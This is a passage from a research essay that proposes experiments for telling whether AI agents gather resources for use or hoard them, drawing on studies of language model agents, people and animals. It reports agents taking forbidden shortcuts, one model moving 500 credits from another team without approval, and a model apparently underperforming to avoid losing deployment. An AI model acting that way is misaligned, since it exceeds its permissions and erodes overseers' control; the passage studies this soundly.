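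Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct mathematics gives a model little reason to acquire resources or resist shutdown. They also acknowledge that the model may have become less likely to express such reasoning while keeping the underlying tendency. The length limit could matter too, because they cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), and a model that had learned to reason for longer might not reach its plan before the cutoff.

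The prompts encourage some of the behaviour. One puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend, then asks whether it would consider "indirect or subtle approaches" to manage disruptions. A model gains and loses nothing by describing such a plan. The test can show how readily a model writes about instrumental strategies, and how training changes that, but not whether the model would gather more of a resource when that resource became more useful, because no resource in the test has any use.

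*AI Agent Economics* (2026), which studies groups of language model agents, makes the same distinction between talk and transactions. Agents may describe loans that never change anyone's balance, and a short software command can redistribute resources without mentioning economics. The paper uses the term "economics" only for systems that change what agents can do later. In its simulations without production, the agents talked and organised public services but made no substantial transfers to one another.

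Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues study something closer to such a system, with agents that work with real files, budgets and tools. In two versions of their tasks, the agents had permission to take a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget. They took it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task and in 1 of 210 when it did not. Permission was the same in both versions and nothing rewarded holding credits, so the difference is evidence that usefulness drove the behaviour.

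In one run, the model GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after reducing its services as far as it safely could. It then moved 500 credits from another team without the required approval. It took only what it needed, which suggests that it took the credits to complete the task. But the task was short and gave it little reason to build up a reserve, so the run is weaker evidence about accumulation.

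## Which experiments could separate use from hoarding?

The planner and the miser both try to score as many points as possible, but the miser also values having units. They behave identically in a single environment, so telling them apart requires a change that affects only one of them, such as a cap on how many units the task can use. The table compares the two agents under six such changes.

| Change | Agent that wants units for use | Agent that also likes having them | Has anyone run it? |
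|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the points a leftover earns | Stops spending above 2/3 of a point | Stops spending at a lower price | Apparently not; a proposal |
| Cap the units the task accepts | Finishes with none | Finishes with a surplus | A proposal; related tests in people |
| Let the agent spend leftovers in a later phase | Keeps units, then spends them | Keeps units, then holds on to them | A proposal; a related test with language models |
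| End the episode at random | Spends early if the end is likely | Waits despite a higher risk | Random endings, but not this test |
| Add a resource that buys nothing | Ignores it | May collect it | A proposal; a related test with language models |
| Make the resource useless midway | Stops gathering it | Goes on gathering it | In animals; a proposal for AI agents |

### Varying the price of a leftover

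In the eight-unit example, suppose a leftover unit earns L points and the agent likes having it as much as b further points. Keeping a unit at the third decision is worth 1.5(L + b) points instead of 1.5L, so the agent stops spending when L exceeds 2/3 − b. An agent that only wants points stops at 0.67, while one with a b of 0.2 stops at 0.47. The experimenter can run the episode with many values of L, find the value at which the agent stops spending, and subtract it from 2/3 to get b.

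This detects likings too weak to show in a single run at L = 0. Measuring a very strong liking requires negative prices. The miser, with b = 1, keeps its units until each leftover unit lowers its score by a third of a point.

Real agents don't switch at one exact value of L, so the experimenter would look for the value at which the agent keeps its units half the time. The error-prone agent of the previous section, whose odds of choosing an action grow about 7.4-fold with each point of advantage, keeps a single unit 50% of the time at L = 2/3. With b = 0.1, it does so 57% of the time. Telling these two agents apart takes several hundred choices from each.

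The test has a serious flaw because it can't distinguish a liking for units from a belief that they may be useful later. Suppose an agent has no liking for units but believes there is a probability q that a fourth decision will follow, where each unit would earn 1 point. It then values a leftover unit at L + q and stops spending when L reaches 2/3 − q. A switch at 0.47 could therefore mean a liking of 0.2 or a belief that there is a one-in-five chance of later use. A mistake about growth has a similar effect. An agent that thinks kept units double will switch at 0.5. The test also assumes that the agent cares about the credit. If it doesn't, the size of the credit won't affect its choices.

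### Capping what the task can use

In another version of the experiment, L is 0 and the task accepts a single delivery of at most 12 units. The agent loses 0.01 points for every unit it keeps at each decision. An agent that values units only for use keeps all eight once, lets them grow to 12 and delivers them. Keeping them longer would only reduce its score.

| Liking per leftover unit | Best plan | Task points | Fees | Units left |
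|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep once, deliver 12 | 12 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Keep twice, deliver 12 of 18 | 12 | 0.26 | 9 |
| 1 | Keep every time | 0 | 0.38 | 27 |

The correct terminal value of a surplus unit is zero here, so the environment doesn't need to reward leftovers. Accumulating still makes sense up to the task's cap, because growing 8 units into 12 raises the task reward by half. If the task accepts 8, 12 or 18 units, an agent that gathers for use should build up exactly that many and deliver them, while the hoarding agent finishes with 27 in all three cases.

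The cap also makes the test far more sensitive to a liking for leftovers. Without the cap, a liking shows at L = 0 only if it exceeds 2/3 of a point per leftover. Because surplus units have no use within the episode, any liking above 0.02 is enough when the cap is in place. Unfortunately, the test also becomes far more sensitive to doubts about the ending. An agent that sees a 3% chance of a later use for its surplus will also finish with nine units.

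Nobody appears to have run this test on AI agents, but psychologists have run a similar one on people. In *Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013), participants could listen to pleasant music or interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. In a second phase they could eat the chocolates, but they knew from the start that they had to leave behind any they didn't eat. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that people who needed 20 noises per chocolate earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while those who needed 120 noises earned 2.5.

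In another version, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, some participants could earn no more than 12 chocolates. They could keep listening to the noise after that, but they listened less than the others and were happier. So the people without a cap were probably not working for the pleasure of it. Because this cap limits earning rather than use, it prevents a large surplus and doesn't show whether someone wants one. That makes it a weaker test than a cap on deliveries.

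Hsee and colleagues attribute the spare chocolates to "mindless accumulation", which means working until one is tired rather than until one has enough. They don't conclude that people valued the spares. In a further experiment, the reward was jokes, which participants had to read within three minutes. The best number of jokes to earn was about 6.6. Participants earned 11.3 on average, but only 6.9 if the researchers had first asked them how many they wanted.

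As a control, an experimenter could ask half of the AI agents, before their first decision, how many units the task can use. If the surplus disappears among those agents, carelessness is the likelier explanation, because agents that really like having units should still accumulate extra ones after answering a question about arithmetic.

### Letting the agent use its leftovers

An experimenter can also give the leftovers a real use by adding the fourth decision that the planner expects and counting only task points, so nobody has to guess a terminal value. An agent that wants units for use and the miser both reach the fourth decision with 27 units. The first agent spends them all, while the miser keeps them and finishes with 40.5.

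The experimenter should run this alongside a version that really stops after three decisions. The agent that wants to use its resources holds 27 units after the third decision when a later phase follows, and none when the episode stops there. The difference shows how much of its accumulation depended on the later phase. The miser holds 27 in both versions. As before, detecting weaker preferences would require a cap on what the last phase accepts.

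*Knowing When to Splurge* (2021) reports an experiment on human saving with much the same structure. Participants received a rising income, then lived off their savings in a retirement phase, and any savings left at the end were worthless. The experiment measured how much they still had at the start of the last period. Unexpected expenses could occur even in retirement, so keeping some of that money was a sensible precaution. Researchers testing for hoarding should remove these expenses from the final phase or calculate how large a reserve they justify.

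Language models do respond to what happens at the end of an episode. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), groups of agents withdrew from a resource over eight periods. In the last period, agents based on Claude took 17.7 units more than their mid-game average, and agents based on Llama took 9.2 more. When the stakes persisted, with a constraint on the reserve still applying in the final period, the increases were 6.0 and 0.6. These analyses are exploratory, and the published error margins are too narrow because they treat members of a group as independent. Still, the direction of the results is consistent with agents saving a resource only while saving has a purpose.

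Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, came closer to the design proposed here. Their agents managed a stock portfolio with the goal of low carbon emissions. They had instructions to pursue profit until the fund passed a set size, and then to sell the high-emission stocks. From that point, those stocks served no purpose. Over the next ten quarters, the researchers measured how far each agent failed to buy the right stocks and how far it failed to sell the old ones.

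Failing to sell was consistently the bigger problem, and it got worse as the profit phase got longer. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost none of the wrong stocks but held on to more and more of the old ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed minimal failures of this kind, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit.

Follow-up tests by Arike and colleagues suggest that the agent was copying its earlier actions, although the result looks like a means turning into a final goal, which the test was designed to catch early. When filler text of the same length replaced the profit phase, the failures mostly shrank. When nonsense replaced only the agent's own earlier replies, the failures grew with the number of those replies, as they would if the agent was copying. Most of the correlations behind this reading were not statistically significant. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had never bought the wrong stocks before,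 began to do so when it took over a portfolio and its history from GPT-4o mini, even though it had no profit phase of its own in which to develop a preference.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models with the two goals swapped, so the agents first bought low-emission stocks and then had to pursue profit. When models took over from GPT-4o mini after a long first phase, most spent each new budget correctly but failed to sell the old holdings. Only GPT-5.1 consistently sold them all within ten quarters. Because agents held on to green stocks as well as profitable ones, inertia seems a better explanation than a preference for wealth.

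Some of the hoarding may be a misunderstanding. In a related test, Menon and colleagues added a sentence saying that the agent's budget included stocks it already held. GPT-5-mini had struggled without this sentence but followed its goal consistently once it was added.

### Ending the episode at random

An agent that doesn't know which decision is its last cannot plan a final sell-off, and the experimenter can vary the risk of waiting. For example, an agent could start with 8 units and a task that accepts up to 12, with no fees. If it keeps all 8 units at the first decision, they grow to 12, but the episode then ends with probability e. Otherwise, the agent makes a second and last decision.

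Spending at once earns 8 points. Waiting earns 12(1 − e) on average, so an agent that wants use waits only if e is below 1/3. An agent that also likes whatever it holds at the end, by b points per unit, loses less when the episode stops early. It waits as long as

e < 1 / (3(1 − b))

With a b of 0.2, the agent waits if the risk is 42% or less, and with a b of 2/3 or more, it waits at any risk. The shift in the risk it accepts measures b, but a belief that the resources have some use after the episode ends would again produce the same shift.

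Without the cap of 12, units could grow forever. If e were also below 1/3, waiting once more would always be better than spending, and an agent that followed this logic would never earn a point.

Experimenters have used random endings with language models, but in games about cooperation. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. At 75%, the horizon came up in 99% of Gemini's explanations and 30% of those from OpenAI's model. OpenAI's model once noted the 75% chance but cooperated anyway to build trust. An agent may therefore read the probability without acting on it, so a test needs to check that behaviour changes with e at all.

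The wording of the instructions matters too. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses two nearly identical prompts. In one, the agent is told that there will be ten rounds, and in the other, only that no end has been announced. This isolates the effect of a known ending, but nobody can calculate the best plan for the second prompt, because it depends on how long the agent expects the game to last. Stating the probability that the game ends after each round would solve this. Hiding the clock would not be enough if every episode had the same length, because, as Pardo and colleagues point out, an agent with a memory can learn to count.

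According to *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025), earlier research found that whether the ending was known, unknown or random affected people's behaviour only in about the last ten rounds. An experiment that averages over a long episode could easily miss such an effect.

### A resource with no use

Another proposed experiment adds a decoy, a second resource that looks and grows like the first but has no use. If gathering the decoy takes a little effort, an agent that wants resources in order to use them should leave it alone once it knows the rules.

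It is harder to predict what a hoarder will do. Someone who hoards money needn't hoard bottle caps, so an agent that ignores the decoy may still like having the real resource. An agent that collects both probably has a general habit of collecting things, or a liking for it. The baseline should be an agent that moves at random, because agents pick some things up by accident, as Shah and colleagues found with shields.

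The agents of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues largely passed a test of this kind, since they hardly ever took a permitted shortcut that had no use. They were more likely to take a shortcut when they needed it. When the shortcut was forbidden, agents took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official route was open and in 37 of 210 if it was blocked. A review of the records from the whole experiment confirmed 83 shortcuts as attempts to complete the task, and in 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first. Agents that wanted credits or access for their own sake would have had less reason to try that route. But each of these shortcuts was a single act, so the result provides little evidence about agents that can build up a stock.

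### Making a resource useless midway

Animal researchers use a standard test called *outcome devaluation* to check whether an action serves a goal. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with a drug that made them sick, and put them back at the lever with the reward switched off so they could learn nothing new during the test. Animals with moderate training pressed less. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a gentler version, in which mice ate their fill of either the flavour they had been working for or a different one. After limited training, they pressed less when they had eaten their fill of the flavour they had been working for.

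In a simulation, the task could stop accepting blue units halfway through an episode while still accepting red ones. An agent that gathered blue units for use should then stop gathering them at once, while one that values having them should continue. But an agent acting out of habit would also continue, and animal researchers infer habit when an animal keeps pressing a lever for a devalued reward.

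Changing how the agent gets blue units could separate habit from a liking for the units. Suppose the familiar action now yields nothing and a new one yields blue units. An agent acting from habit would repeat the old action, while an agent that likes blue units should look for the new one. The Keys and Chests agents would be good candidates for this test, since nobody knows whether they valued keys or merely headed for them.

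Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation test for language model agents, which they have not run. One copy of the agent trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenters then make one outcome worthless and test both copies without feedback. A strong habit should appear only after long training. The experimenters also check whether the agent still knows which action earns which outcome, because an agent that has lost this knowledge would keep taking the action for a reason other than habit. If they can identify the part of the network that links a cue directly to an action, they switch it off and see whether the agent stops.

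Varying the amount of training may not work. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts to create habits in people through long practice. Checking what the agent knows is more useful here and requires only one question.

Another of Schulz and Scheuber's experiments suggests a way to test whether an agent comes to like something because it is useful. They gave pairs of identical copies of a small model the same actions and the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In a version with resources, both copies would gather the same units and receive the same points, but only one copy's points would depend on its units. Both would then enter an environment where units are useless. If only that copy kept gathering them, the units' earlier usefulness would be the cause, which is how Mill thought people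 come to love money.

### Business habits from training text

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about running shops, most of which assumes that the shop will open again the next day. A model that finishes with a full warehouse may just be continuing that kind of text. Schulz and Scheuber consider continuation of familiar text the most important rival explanation for any claim to have found a human-like state in a language model. Among the 43 studies they reviewed, none of those that used a model trained on text had ruled it out with a test.

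Schulz and Scheuber suggest giving the agent's instructions to at least two models from different developers and asking them to predict what the agent will do and what a person would do. If the models predict the surplus, it doesn't show whether the agent likes to hold stock or is continuing familiar text. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower again after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted both changes and their approximate size.

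When an agent has gone through further training, no instructions contain the whole cause of its behaviour. One proposed comparison is therefore with a *told copy*, which is the same model before that training, with a description of the training in its prompt. If the told copy also hoards, reading about the training was enough to produce the behaviour.

An easier experiment is to repeat the eight-unit example with the units called "stock", "cash" or "blue tokens". If a surplus appears only when they are called "stock", it probably comes from text about shops in the model's training data. Agents trained from scratch in a maze avoid this problem because they haven't been trained on text.

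### Following the scoring rule

If the instructions say that leftovers count, an agent that keeps them may only be doing as it was told. If leftovers are worth nothing (L = 0) and the ending is clearly stated, obedience can't explain a surplus, but it can explain an empty warehouse, especially if the instructions add that unused stock is a waste. The prompt should therefore state the rule about leftovers without giving advice about it.

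Unclear instructions can make a model seem to have a motive. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which a model learns that if it scores above 50% in arithmetic, it will not be deployed and will lose some of its knowledge. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looked like self-preservation. Its reasoning showed that it often thought the user wanted a low score. After two different clarifications, the rate fell to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to the rate of ordinary mistakes.

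An agent may keep 27 units because it infers that its employer would want a well-stocked business. A version of the task that states the employer's wishes plainly would test this. It helps to list such explanations before the experiment starts, and the protocol in *Model Incrimination* begins with that step.

### Agents that miss the best plan

All these predictions assume an agent that finds the best plan, but many agents don't. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), a model that had to pay coins to enter rooms sometimes acted as if it had run out, despite having plenty left and being informed of this. An agent this confused could finish with a surplus for no reason. Models have improved a lot since then, but the experiment still has to show that the tested model can do the arithmetic.

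Trained agents can fail at a task even when the rewards favor solving it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that could earn reward, up to a strict limit, by satisfying three simulated needs. In every layout checked, some way of solving the task earned more than that limit, but the agents satisfied their needs and left the task unsolved. In a test with a cap on useful units, the same kind of failure could be mistaken for hoarding.

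Devaluation has a version of this problem too, because an agent may learn that a reward has changed in one place without adjusting what it does elsewhere. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduces a measure of this failure that applies only to learning methods that can find a near-optimal policy given enough data. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) explains that the failure is common because many methods cannot apply the change to situations the agent has not visited recently. Before concluding that an agent is attached to blue units, the experimenter should check that it adapts to a change of the same size that is unrelated to holding, such as a goal that moves.

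The direction of an agent's errors can also help separate use from hoarding. In the price test, an experimenter can set L to 0.1 below the break-even value and then to 0.1 above it. Keeping a unit is a mistake at the lower setting, spending it is a mistake at the higher one, and either mistake loses the agent 0.15 points. An agent that is merely clumsy should make both mistakes about equally often, but one that likes having units will wrongly keep them more often than it wrongly spends them.

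### What to report

A score that combines task reward with credit for leftovers should always be reported with the task reward, the final holdings and the credit listed separately. In the original eight-unit example with L = 1, the scorer finishes with 27 units and no task points, so its score is 27 with the credit and 0 without it. If the experimenter runs the episode again and tells the agent that leftovers earn nothing, it scores 18. Removing the credit from recorded runs, as Yan and colleagues did for CEO Arena, would produce only the score of 0, since the 18 requires a new run. An experiment about motives needs both scores because the difference between them shows how much the credit changed the agent's behaviour.

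Experiments should report an agent's holdings at every decision, next to the holdings under the best plan. In a simulated fishery in *Theory of Scene* (2026), it was best to catch all the remaining fish in the last of 120 rounds, while groups that did so earlier had failed. Both outcomes leave zero fish, so a final count can't distinguish them. The comparison with the best plan also shows when a surplus begins, and readers can compare that surplus with a random agent's.

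Readers also need the exact wording of the terminal rule and the ending as the agent saw them, the agent's answers when asked what leftovers are worth and whether anything happens after the episode, and the number of runs and how much their results varied. For language models, Schulz and Scheuber would add the model versions and every forecast, including the wrong ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that much depends on whether training includes levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy, so a report on a trained agent should state how often the agent had useless leftovers before the test.
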